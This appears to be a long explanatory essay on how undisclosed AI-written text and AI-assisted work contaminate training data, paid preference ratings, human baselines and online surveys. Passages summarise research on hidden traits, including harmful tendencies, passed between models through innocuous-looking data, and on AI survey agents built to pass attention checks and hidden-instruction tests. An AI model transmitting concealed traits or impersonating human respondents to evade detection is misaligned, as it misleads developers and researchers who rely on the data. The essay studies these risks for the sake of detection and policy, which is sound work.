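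In 2025 Anthropic agreed to the largest payment so far, $1.5 billion, to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The payment had nothing to do with whether humans had written the books. The judge had already ruled that training on the books was fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. The settlement comes to about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, before legal fees. To qualify, a book needed a standard book number and a US copyright registration made within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication.

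Nobody had to prove that a person wrote the books, because Anthropic downloaded them in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT was released. But the settlement terms reward registration, and authors who register must now disclose AI material. If a future settlement used the same terms for books published in 2026, an author who had disclaimed three AI chapters could still collect the full amount, because the payment was per book. Paying per page of human text would bring back the financial penalty for disclosure.

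Whether developers should have to pay for human text may depend on how much new text people still write. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (Liang and Lu, 2026) describes an economic model by Yang and Zhang in which generous fair use benefits society while training data are abundant but does harm once new human work becomes scarce.

### What a crawler can filter on

A developer who wanted to remove AI text by reading disclosures would find something to read under each set of rules, but not much.

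| Rules | What a crawler could use | Why it removes so little |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Exclusions listed in the US register | Most web text is unregistered, and entries don't identify passages |
| Liability | AI certifications in some court filings | Clients, insurers and editors keep most other disclosures private |
| Labelling laws | Notices on some news text, and watermarks | Editorial review removes the need for a notice, and only a few organisations can read the watermarks |
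| Platform and publisher rules | Journal statements, Steam's descriptions, tags on code | Many platforms keep the answers private, and many people don't answer truthfully |

Suppose a third of English webpages contain AI text and only 3.5% of those disclose it, the rate Russell and colleagues found in newspapers. Discarding every page with a disclosure would lower the AI share from 33% to 32%. Discarding the pages flagged by the detector Open Pangram would lower it to about 12%, at the error rates Visokay and colleagues measured. But this would also discard more than a quarter of the human-written pages that mix English with another language, some of which contain the kind of rare text that model collapse threatens.

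The signals that crawlers routinely read are about permission. A site's robots.txt file lists which parts crawlers may copy, and companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to obey it. The file doesn't show who wrote the pages, and it may make contamination worse, because people who have put work into their writing have more reason to block crawlers. Suppose 240 of 1,000 pages are AI-written, and a quarter of the human-written pages block AI crawlers while none of the AI-written pages do. The crawler then collects 810 pages, and the AI share rises from 24% to 30%.

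Developers can also reduce the AI text in their data by choosing their sources, without relying on anyone to disclose AI use. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI text appears on about 6% of pages on .edu and .gov sites, compared with 30% on .com sites. It appears on 12% of pages on the sites with the most important incoming links, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27% on the least connected sites. But the least connected sites include those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a Louisville dog-walking service, along with many personal pages, so a developer who drops them loses much of what only individuals write down.

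### What developers must disclose about their data

California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a summary of their training data that covers its sources, when they collected it, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and whether they used synthetic data. The EU's AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to summarize their training data.

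Neither can reveal AI text that the developer doesn't know about. The EU's template covers synthetic data that the provider made or commissioned, but not AI text collected with ordinary webpages. The collection dates may be the most useful part, because they help readers estimate how much AI text a crawl contains. Based on estimates by Visokay and colleagues, a crawl from January 2025 would have contained about 11% AI pages, less than half the share in August 2026.

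Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, compare such summaries to nutrition labels and identify three fallacies behind them. Lawmakers assume that the required information is enough for their goal, that companies will report it accurately, and that publishing it will change what companies do. All three assumptions are doubtful for contamination. An outsider would need a sample of the data to estimate how much is AI-written, and the summaries don't have to include one. Checking a summary against the finished model is extremely difficult, so enforcement may depend on complaints from data sellers or workers who know the summary is wrong. And a customer who learned that a model's training data were 20% AI text would have little idea whether that was a problem.

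A developer could at least run a detector on a random sample of its training data and publish the result with the detector's error rates. That would cost little compared with training the model. But a company that did this alone would be in much the same position as the freelancer, because it would be disclosing a defect that its competitors presumably share.

### A right to old human text

While the AI share rises, people are making less human text openly available. One reason is that publishers now get fewer visitors for each page that tech companies crawl. According to the internet company Cloudflare, Google crawled about two pages for every visitor it sent to a publisher a decade ago, and 18 by June 2025. By then, OpenAI crawled 1,500 pages per visitor and Anthropic 60,000. A site funded by advertising earns nothing from a reader who gets the answer from a chatbot. Many publishers have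 responded with paywalls, blocks on crawlers and exclusive licences. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that within a single year, owners had fully restricted more than a quarter of the most actively maintained sources in C4, a widely used training collection.

Websites that block crawlers reduce the text available for training, and people may also be writing less in public. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs estimated in 2024 that activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites in Russia and China, where access to the chatbot was limited. Programmers were asking their questions in private instead, which left no answers for crawlers to collect. Programming questions suit chatbots unusually well, so the fall may have been smaller on other subjects.

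Burden and colleagues fear that the spread of AI text will entrench the companies that collected their data early. They compare text from before 2022 to steel made before the first nuclear explosions. Makers of sensitive instruments value that steel because it is free of fallout. Companies that run email, messaging or spelling services hold large private stores of pre-2022 text, and newcomers can't now collect their own.

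European competition law could give a newcomer access to another company's data, but only in narrow circumstances. The newcomer would have to show that the company holding the data dominates its market, hinders rivals by refusing access, and has no good justification for refusing. The holder can cite copyright, trade secrets or privacy in response, and a start-up may run out of money before the case ends. Germany passed a provision on access to data in 2021, but it has yet to prove effective.

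Burden and colleagues therefore propose rules requiring holders of large uncontaminated collections to share them at a reasonable price with anyone who shows a need. They also propose a "data trustee", perhaps an international organisation, that would store surviving data from before 2022, add later text that it can verify as human-written, and charge developers for access. Some of the fees would go to the main contributors. In some cases developers could train on the data without receiving a copy.

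The proposal itself discusses the privacy objection. A single enormous store of human writing would be a target for hackers and for anyone who wanted to contaminate it. It would also have to stay secure and politically independent for decades.

The case for compulsion is weaker for public webpages, because Common Crawl has archived them since 2008 and anyone can download the archive. Newcomers mainly lack private material, such as old emails and messages, whose writers never expected a stranger to train a model on them. The right would therefore help newcomers most where the privacy objection is strongest. Old text also goes out of date. A model trained only on writing from before 2022 would lack information about later years, so the trustee would need a steady supply of new human text and a way to distinguish it from writing like the freelancer's article.

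## AI use by people paid to write and rate training data

Developers can choose whom they pay for new writing and ratings and can forbid them to use AI, but they can't question the people who wrote old web pages. The companies that recruit paid writers and raters do restrict AI use, and one restricts even grammar checkers. Some workers use AI anyway, and the bans give them almost no reason to admit it.

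### From developer to contractor

OpenAI can pay a data company such as Mercor to find out which of two ChatGPT replies people prefer. Mercor recruits contractors to compare the replies and others to check their work. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) cites an internal document showing that OpenAI's projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors. On one project, described in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, some of which contain sensitive personal details. They rate the chatbot's replies and check, among other things, that it isn't flattering the user.

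These contractors vary widely in background and pay. Handshake connects "fellows" with AI labs to write prompts and judge answers in their academic fields. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a man in Brighton who answered an advertisement from the data company Outlier because he needed extra money before starting a PhD in literature. At the lower-paid end, an AFP report that the sociologist Casilli reposted in *New Report by AFP* describes a Venezuelan woman in Medellín who works for five platforms and earns 5 to 25 US cents per task.

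Workers paid per task earn more by working faster. At 10 cents a task, a worker who spends a minute on each earns $6 an hour, but could earn $18 by copying a chatbot's verdict in 20 seconds. Specialists are often paid by the hour, which weakens this incentive but doesn't remove the temptation to use AI. One contractor who lost their job over AI use told Cox they had needed "a little boost" and felt no joy in the work.

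According to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, American platforms generally pay when workers submit a task, while Chinese ones often pay only after checking it. Checking first means workers lose more when an answer is rejected, but it also leaves honest workers unpaid for hours of work.

The data company Mercor could also lose money by disclosing AI use. It earns a margin on what clients pay for each contractor, and a client might refuse to pay for ratings if Mercor disclosed that a chatbot had produced them. The company has good reason to catch AI use before the client does, but less reason to report how much it missed.

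### What the rules forbid

Handshake's *Original Work and Prohibition on Usage of LLMs Policy* is the strictest of five published sets of rules. Mercor's *LLM Usage Policy* permits some help with language, while Mindrift treats AI text as unoriginal even after light editing. Outlier's *Community Guidelines*, which cover all of Scale AI's platforms, and Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Acceptable Use Policy* restrict outside tools and automation more generally.

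| Company | What it forbids | What it allows | What a contractor risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handshake | AI help with ideas, content, solutions, grammar or formatting | Tools it has authorised in writing | Suspended pay, rejected work, removal |
| Mercor | Using AI to judge model answers, write justifications or predict what code will do | Grammar corrections and light rephrasing | Flagged work and, by its statement to Cox, immediate removal |
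| Mindrift | AI-generated content, unless a task explicitly permits it | Internet research without copying | A closed account, cancelled payments, a permanent ban |
| Outlier | Bots, scripts and third-party tools | Tools that an administrator requires | Removal from tasks, a disabled account |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk | Automated methods of completing tasks | Scripts that help workers find tasks | A suspended or closed account, a forfeited balance |

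A contractor could break these rules without meaning to. Mercor's public policy lets contractors correct their grammar with AI, but the company's spokesperson told Cox that its contracts "strictly prohibit the use of LLMs to complete projects". Instructions that Cox obtained for people reviewing other contractors' work on OpenAI projects ban even Grammarly and machine translation, and someone working in a second language may depend on both. Outlier's contractors also may not copy project material off the platform, so pasting two replies into a chatbot to compare them is a breach, however they use the answer.

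None of the published rules promises milder treatment to a contractor who admits using AI. A contractor who has already submitted ratings made by a chatbot could lose the same pay and the same job by admitting it as by getting caught, so, as with copyright registration, she has no financial reason to confess.

A ban on AI use may stop a worker from using it. If a chatbot would save her $200 worth of time over a project, and dismissal would cost her $2,000, she is better off working unaided once the chance of being caught exceeds 10%. A developer mainly wants this deterrent, but it gets no honest information about the people who use AI anyway.

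Reviewers look for repetitive wording, overused dashes and suspiciously fast work, according to Cox. Their instructions forbid AI detectors as unreliable. Reviewers also may not explain their suspicions, because that could help contractors hide AI use. This secrecy may help catch people, but it also makes it hard for innocent contractors to defend themselves. Handshake suspends payment as soon as it believes a contractor used AI, and "may" let the contractor offer evidence. It requires contractors to keep drafts and notes for 90 days, which could clear someone who wrote a long prompt, but choosing the better of two answers produces no drafts.

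### A possible second breach

A contractor who used a chatbot may also have broken the chatbot provider's terms. OpenAI forbids customers from using its output to develop competing models, and Anthropic and Google have similar restrictions. Suppose a freelancer rates replies for OpenAI and copies her ratings from Anthropic's Claude. If she tells her data company, she admits to breaking her contract with it and perhaps Anthropic's terms as well, since her ratings help train a competing model.

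If she had used ChatGPT, there would have been no second breach, because the model she was helping to develop belongs to OpenAI. She may not know whose model it is, since data companies often conceal the client's name. It is also debatable whether someone who copies a few verdicts is "developing" a model.

The known enforcement has been against companies. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken its terms of service. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. No provider seems to have publicly pursued an individual rater. A rater caught by a provider would most likely lose her chatbot account, which adds little to the risks she already faces.

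The terms may matter more to the data company. A note in its files that Claude wrote 400 of the answers it sold to OpenAI would be a useful disclosure, but it would also document the use of a rival's output in training. A cautious company might delete the answers and keep no record of them. This would keep those 400 answers out of the dataset, but nobody could then use them to estimate how many other AI-written answers went undetected.

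### How many contractors use AI

The best-known estimate of AI use by crowd workers is now out of date. Around 1 June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk $1 each to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a classifier on summaries from before chatbots and others written by ChatGPT. It classed 21 of the 46 new summaries as AI-written, or 15 under a stricter threshold, which gives the often-quoted range of 33–46%.

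Five workers had typed their summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier judged all five to be human, which is some evidence against false positives. But there were only 46 summaries, so sampling error alone could put the stricter estimate anywhere from 20% to 45%. Summarising is also tedious for people and easy for chatbots, so the estimate may overstate AI use on other tasks at the time.

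The following month, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, tested ways to discourage AI use on another platform, Prolific. They assigned 720 workers at random to nine versions of the summarising task. Some workers saw a request to write in their own words, and others an explicit instruction not to use ChatGPT or other AI. Some saw the abstract only as an image, and others couldn't copy and paste. The classifier gave these estimates of AI use:

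| Instruction | No obstacle | Abstract as an image | No copying and pasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about AI | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Use your own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Do not use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Combining the explicit instruction with either obstacle cut AI use by just over 40%. The polite request alone had almost no effect. Chatbots can now read images, so showing the text as an image would probably stop far fewer people than it did in 2023.

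The researchers also asked everyone afterwards whether they had used ChatGPT. Among workers who faced no obstacle to using it, the explicit ban reduced admissions from 15.8% to 3.0%, while the classifier's estimate of actual use fell only from 27.6% to 24.0%. A ban that mainly leads people to deny AI use would be the worst outcome for a data collector. The results in the other two conditions are less clear, and admissions rose under the ban when workers couldn't paste. Averaged over the three conditions, the ban reduced admissions by about 40% and estimated use by about 24%. Each of the nine groups had only about 80 people, so the difference between these two reductions is suggestive at best.

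Self-reports of AI use were unreliable. The researchers identified 31 workers who had almost certainly used AI, because they finished impossibly fast or pasted in remnants of ChatGPT's web page, but only 11 of them admitted it. The published version, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, adds that workers who admitted AI use took 21.9% less time than the rest. At the study's pay of about £10 an hour, that would raise earnings to about £12.80 an hour. This gain is modest, so it makes sense that small obstacles deterred some workers.

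*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen AI-generated responses in their data. Because this counts researchers rather than workers or answers, it can't show whether AI use has risen since 2023. People worried about the problem were also more likely to answer the survey. Still, the true share of researchers affected may be higher, since 60% of those with over five years' experience had seen AI text and others may have missed it.

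Nine of the 44 researchers had workers who volunteered that they had used AI. Workers who disclosed this could expect a mixed response. After finding AI use, 17 researchers rejected submissions, 17 blocked workers and seven withheld payment, while 13 took no action against workers. Twenty-five excluded at least some of the AI responses, and 12 kept some with a warning label. Six kept some without any special treatment, so later users of those datasets have no way to know that the data include AI responses.

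Reporting on the data companies suggests that AI use is common there too. One contractor told Cox that people lose their jobs over it "all the time". Another said that when reviewers ask colleagues in chat channels whether an example is AI, the answer is usually yes. But reviewers post the examples they already suspect, and Cox spoke to only a handful of people. These accounts establish that bans on AI in well-known projects have failed to stop its use, but they don't establish that as much as a third or a half of the data is affected.

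All of these studies concern writing. Apparently nobody has published a comparable estimate for ratings, which make up much of preference data. A rating copied from an AI has no style to examine. A reviewer can notice that a contractor submitted it too quickly, but the contractor can avoid this by waiting.

### A preference that nobody has

Suppose people are shown pairs of equally good answers, one long and one short, and don't care about length. They pick the longer answer 50% of the time. A chatbot, however, picks it 70% of the time. If 40% of the supposedly human ratings come from that chatbot, the longer answer wins

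0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 70% = 58%

of the comparisons. The developer concludes that people slightly prefer long answers.

To tune a model, the developer usually trains a second model, called a reward model, to turn such comparisons into scores. A standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, chooses the scores so that the difference between two answers' scores equals the logarithm of the odds that one beats the other. Here the difference is

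ln(0.58 / 0.42) ≈ 0.32

in favour of the longer answer. With human ratings alone, it would have been ln(0.5 / 0.5), or zero.

Tuning can magnify a bonus as small as 0.32. Developers typically reward the model for high scores and penalise it for drifting from its earlier behaviour. If the penalty has weight β, the best strategy under that trade-off multiplies the odds of writing the longer answer by e^(0.32/β). If β is 0.1 and the model originally wrote long and short answers equally often, the odds become about 25 to 1, so it would write the long answer 96% of the time. Developers often stop tuning before a model reaches this point, and they can correct for length if they think of it, but the chatbot may have other biases they haven't thought of.

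Collecting more ratings doesn't help. With 100,000 of them, the usual margin of error around the 58% is only about 0.3 percentage points, so the developer becomes very confident in the wrong number. When careless human raters choose answers at random, as one contractor told Cox they sometimes did, the signal is weaker but still points in the right direction. If people prefer the accurate answer 80% of the time and 40% of ratings are random, the accurate answer still wins 68% of comparisons.

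Ordinary quality checks can miss the chatbot's bias or even reward it. Data companies often compare raters with one another and distrust those who disagree. Two people who are indifferent to length will agree about half the time by chance, while two who copy the same chatbot will nearly always agree. The copied ratings then look more reliable than the honest ones. (More elaborate scoring methods, such as peer prediction, try to reward honest answers that no one can verify.)

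### Traits hidden in the data

AI-written training examples can pass on hidden traits as well as visible habits. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only correctly formatted lists and trained another copy of the original model on 10,000 of them. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy answered "owl" more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. In a similar experiment, training a copy on number lists from a model with harmful tendencies made it more likely to give harmful answers, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

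The effect largely depended on the two models having the same starting point. Numbers from one company's model did not generally give another company's model a preference for owls. Cloud and colleagues explain this by showing mathematically that if two networks begin with identical internal settings and one is changed slightly, training the other to imitate almost any of the changed network's outputs pushes its settings in a similar direction. The result gives no reason to expect this when the networks begin with different settings.

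Later work has found the effect both more fragile and more general. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi et al., 2025) traced it to a small number of places where models with different biases would have written different words or numbers, and found that paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it. But *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali et al., 2026) showed that training on comparisons selected from an ordinary preference dataset could produce an unrelated trait, and that this worked across different kinds of model. The researchers selected those comparisons to produce the trait, which a tired contractor using a chatbot would not be doing.

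Whether hidden traits could spread through paid data work therefore depends partly on which chatbot the contractor uses. If she writes example answers for OpenAI with ChatGPT, the chatbot may share a starting point with the model in training, so the original effect is possible. If she uses Claude, the effect is much less likely. But ChatGPT is the legally safer choice for her, because using it avoids breaking a rival's terms.

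The experiments also used far purer data than a developer would get from contractors. Every example came from a single model with one strong trait, whereas contractors use several chatbots and mix the results with their own work. Nobody has shown that undisclosed AI use by contractors has transmitted a hidden trait to a commercial model. Visible habits are the more immediate concern, because a model can learn stock phrases, excessive praise or a political slant from any chatbot whose answers it imitates, even if the two models had different starting points.

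### When the chatbot is the better judge

A developer might reasonably prefer some AI-assisted work even where it is forbidden. In the 2023 prevention study, the summaries that the classifier labelled AI-written kept 40.1% of the abstracts' essential keywords, against 31.2% for the human ones. Workers explicitly told not to use AI also kept fewer keywords in their summaries. In another 2023 experiment, Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues found that ChatGPT labelled tweets and news articles more accurately than crowd workers.

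Developers also use AI ratings openly. In 2022 Anthropic described a method called constitutional AI, in which a model compares answers according to written principles. Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google later compared summaries from models tuned on AI feedback or human feedback with those from a model tuned on neither. Human judges preferred the AI-feedback summaries to the untuned model's 71% of the time, and the human-feedback summaries 73% of the time. Chatbots have improved greatly since these studies, so an unaided contractor may well be worse than a chatbot at checking a proof or a program.

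This is a good argument against banning all AI help. Of the 120 researchers who told Velutharambath and colleagues when AI use was acceptable, 61 thought it could be partly acceptable, most often for polishing language, and only 14 said it never was. But a summary with more keywords, though better for a developer who wants good summaries, is worse for one who wants to know how people summarise. The AI summaries in the 2023 study were also much more alike than the human ones.

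The defence also fails to justify concealment. If chatbot ratings are good enough, the developer can generate them directly for a fraction of a contractor's fee, using a model she has chosen and tested. When contractors supply them secretly, she pays the human price and can't correct for the chatbot's biases. In the length example, a developer who knew that 40% of the ratings came from a chatbot that chose the longer answer 70% of the time could subtract its contribution and recover the true 50%. Without the share, the same result of 58% has several explanations:

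| Share of ratings from the chatbot | How often people themselves prefer the longer answer |
|---|---|
| 0% | 58% |
| 40% | 50% |
| 60% | 40% |

People might like long answers, be indifferent or actually prefer short ones. More ratings from the same mixture can't settle which is true.

The developer also loses an independent check on her AI judge. Suppose the judge agrees with people 70% of the time, and she tests it against ratings she believes came from people. If 40% of these are copies of the judge's verdicts, the measured agreement is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 100%, or 82%. She may decide the judge is now good enough to replace people, even though the test partly compared the judge with itself.

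### Paying people to say so

Companies can recover some of this information if contractors can afford to disclose it. Velutharambath and colleagues suggest that, where a study allows AI, researchers should record which tool people used, what kind of help it gave and how heavily they relied on it. Suppose the freelancer submits 1,000 ratings at $1 each, 400 of them made with AI, and expects another $2,000 of work. Under a strict ban, she would lose $2,400 whether she admitted using AI or was caught. If the company instead paid 70 cents for each declared AI rating and kept her on, admitting it would cost her $120. Hiding it would then pay only if the chance of being caught were below 5%. Someone who used no AI would have little reason to claim otherwise, because declaring it on all 1,000 ratings would cost her $300.

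This would suit a project that can use both kinds of rating, but not one that needs only human judgment. It also wouldn't solve the problem of rival providers' terms, since a contractor who declares that she used Claude on an OpenAI project would still be admitting a possible breach. The company could avoid that by supplying an approved tool, which Handshake's policy already allows for. The tool could also log its contribution to each answer, so the record wouldn't depend on the contractor's memory or honesty. If the tool ran on the developer's own model, the ban on training competitors wouldn't apply, but hidden traits could pass more easily to the next version. The developer could at least use the log to train a second version without the tool-assisted answers and compare the two.

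## AI use in human baselines, control groups and surveys

If a contractor copies her ratings from a chatbot, the developer tunes its model on the wrong preferences. The developer may also misjudge how good the finished model is if people copy from a chatbot during testing.

People play three roles in tests and surveys. They set the human baseline that a model has to beat, form the control group that works without AI, or give opinions and report experiences, such as which of two summaries reads better or whether a shampoo is any good. Hidden AI use distorts the score in the first two roles. In the third, it can replace the human opinion or experience that the researcher wanted to measure. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) point out in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* that an AI agent can discuss shampoo fluently but has never used it.

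### Which way the error goes

If some people in a human baseline secretly copy a chatbot's answers, the effect on the baseline depends on whether the chatbot is better or worse at the task than they are.

| Unaided people score | Their chatbot scores | Measured baseline | Model under test scores | True result | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 90 | 72 | 70 | Model ahead by 10 | Model behind by 2 |
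| 80 | 50 | 68 | 70 | Model behind by 10 | Model ahead by 2 |
| 60 | 70 (the model under test) | 64 | 70 | Model ahead by 10 | Model ahead by 6 |

If people score H on their own, a chatbot scores C and a share u of participants copy it, the measured human baseline is (1 − u)H + uC. Copying raises the baseline when the chatbot outscores people, which makes the model under test look weaker, and lowers it when the chatbot does worse, which makes the model look stronger. If participants copy the model under test itself, the gap between the model and the baseline shrinks but never changes sign. Raised baselines should become more common as chatbots improve. Lowered baselines remain a risk on new tests that researchers design to be hard for AI, where an inflated claim that a model beat the experts would attract the most attention.

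Hidden AI use in a control group shrinks the measured effect of AI. Suppose AI raises scores from 50 to 70, and 30% of the control group secretly uses it with the same benefit. The control group then averages 56, so the measured gain is 14 points instead of 20. If a share u of the control group uses AI and benefits equally, the measured effect is the true effect times 1 − u. The number of participants needed to detect the effect as reliably grows with 1/(1 − u)², so in this example the researcher would need about twice as many.

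If the 30% of the control group who used AI admitted it, the researcher could divide the measured effect of 14 by 0.7 to recover the full effect of 20. Dropping them from the analysis would be riskier. People who turn to AI may be worse at the task than those who don't, so the remaining control group would no longer resemble the group with AI.

### How evaluators recruit, pay and monitor people

Published evaluations rarely contain enough detail to estimate u. In a 2025 position paper, Kevin Wei, Patricia Paskov and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines and argued that current methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to support firm comparisons between people and models. *HumanVQA* (2026) describes an audit of 101 tests for models that interpret images. Of these, 49 had a human baseline, but only one report gave a time limit and only one gave the screen resolution. The audit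 recorded 14 details of each test, but had no separate entry for whether participants could use AI.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, recommends that developers state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and which resources they could use. The information on resources would show readers whether participants were allowed to use a chatbot, but not whether anyone used one against the rules.

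*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) examined language technology papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that many left out basic facts about how their human judges had evaluated texts. Researchers increasingly use such judgments to check whether an AI judge is reliable. As with paid ratings, that check is of little use if some of the people copied their verdicts from an AI.

Pay can make participants more tempted to use AI. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviewed 88 studies of people making decisions with AI. Of these, 47 mentioned a bonus on top of base pay and 41 mentioned only base pay. One study paid $1 for taking part, plus a $5 bonus for getting more than 65% of the answers right. Such a bonus rewards effort, but participants could also earn it by asking a chatbot.

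*ChatBench* (2025), which compares people working alone with people using a chatbot, tested a bonus for correct answers and raised the concern that it could encourage cheating. Average accuracy was higher with the bonus in 19 of 27 comparisons, which could mean more effort or more cheating. The paper offers some evidence against cheating: when people corrected a wrong answer after using the study's chatbot, the new answer matched the chatbot's in 63 of 66 cases. But these cases come from the part of the study where AI was allowed, so they can't show that people worked unaided in the other part.

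### METR's software developers

The research organisation METR monitored its participants much more closely. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers completed 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. METR recruited them through its professional networks and outreach to active contributors, and paid them $150 an hour. The developers listed their tasks in advance, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. Most recorded their screens while they worked.

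The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards still believed it had made them 20% faster. They had no obvious reason to lie about this, so even honest answers about how much AI helped can't replace a control group.

The researchers checked 54 recordings of tasks on which AI was banned and found AI use in three, or about 6%, at least one of them apparently accidental. At that rate, hidden use would have reduced a true slowdown of about 20% to the measured 19%. It can't explain why the developers were slower with AI, since it would shrink the measured difference but not reverse it. The checking was laborious, as the team labelled 143 hours of video by hand, which covered only 29% of the working time. The ban also still allowed search engines, some of which use AI to produce their results.

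One participant said afterwards that he probably wouldn't join another such study because he didn't want to do half his work without AI. This reluctance had become a serious problem by the next trial, which began in August 2025. METR (2026) reports that more developers declined to take part because of it, and that 30% to 50% of participants said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

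Suppose AI saves 40% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 5% on the rest, for an average of 22.5%. If he withholds half of the tasks with 40% savings, the average saving on those he submits is about 17%. The trial would then underestimate how much time AI saves him, even though he has broken no rule and hidden nothing from METR. Full disclosure wouldn't fix this, because the withheld tasks never enter the trial.

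The new data covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the ten developers who returned from the first trial were an estimated 18% faster, and the 47 newcomers an estimated 4% faster. Both margins of error include no effect. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates a 20% speedup after trying to adjust for the missing tasks and developers, using assumptions chosen to favor a high estimate.

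Measuring time had also become harder because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran. METR is therefore considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to work either with AI on every task or without it on every task. That would stop developers from choosing tasks based on whether AI was likely to be available, but even more of them might refuse to join.

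### Surveys that AI can answer

Survey researchers usually can't record respondents' screens, and many pay strangers a dollar or two per response. They have long relied on attention checks, such as an instruction to pick a particular option. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI respondent that passed such checks in 99.8% of 6,000 trials.

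The system gave each simulated person an age, income, education and home state, and kept a record of earlier answers so that later ones would be consistent. It imitated reading time and mouse movements, and made plausible typing errors. Simulated people with little education got 30% of state capitals right, and those with postgraduate degrees got 95.5%. When a question told humans to type 17 and AI systems to type the first digits of pi, the system always typed 17. It did all this with a general prompt of about 500 words.

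The experiment showed that AI can complete a survey convincingly, but it did not measure how often this happens. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that Westwood fails to distinguish between people using AI to help with answers, people sending an agent to complete a survey, and agents that maintain accounts on a survey platform by themselves. Maintaining an account is much harder for an agent because platforms check identities and track behaviour over time. They also complain that Westwood withheld his code. One of these critics works for the survey company Prolific and another used to advise it, so they also have an interest in the dispute.

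*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurements so far. The researchers tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people surveyed in person, then kept the five that most people passed and many agents failed. These include checks of typing patterns and hidden instructions that only software would read. They then surveyed between 76 and 205 respondents on each of seven platforms.

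| Source of respondents | Share failing at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| People surveyed in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

Prolific's rate did not differ significantly from that of the people surveyed in person. Failing a test doesn't prove that an agent answered, since a person who pastes in text can fail too. The tests may also miss people who get some help from a chatbot but type their answers themselves.

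The survey asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Mechanical Turk respondents gave an average rating of 2.33, against 0.86 from people surveyed in person. After Zhang and colleagues removed the suspect responses, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22 and was no longer significantly different from the in-person average. Without the tests, a researcher might have concluded that online workers have unusually relaxed views about AI.

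One custom-built agent, whose designer knew the tests, evaded all four tests it tried to beat. It took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid participants $1, so using it would be profitable only if its cost fell by more than 84%. Someone who wants to sway a poll might accept the loss. If 50 of a poll's 1,000 responses came from such agents, they could turn an even split into 52.5% to 47.5%. Running them would cost about $311, but their owner would also need 50 accounts that had passed the platform's identity checks.

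A study funded by Prolific flagged under 1% of about 4,800 survey responses from 12 companies as coming from AI agents, and around 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* The lead author, a Prolific employee, thinks even those came mostly from old-fashioned bots, because the answers were poor and real chatbots answered the survey better than people did. Prolific's detector made no errors on 249 test surveys, but Westwood notes that outside researchers can't check it. The study also recruited people with high approval ratings, so its results may not apply to less carefully chosen participants.

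### People who use AI for some of their answers

More participants seem to use AI for individual answers than have an agent complete the study for them. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) found that 34% of participants from a popular research platform said they used AI to help with open-ended questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reports a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with such a question. That is an upper limit on AI use, since people copy text for other reasons, but one response included the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do".

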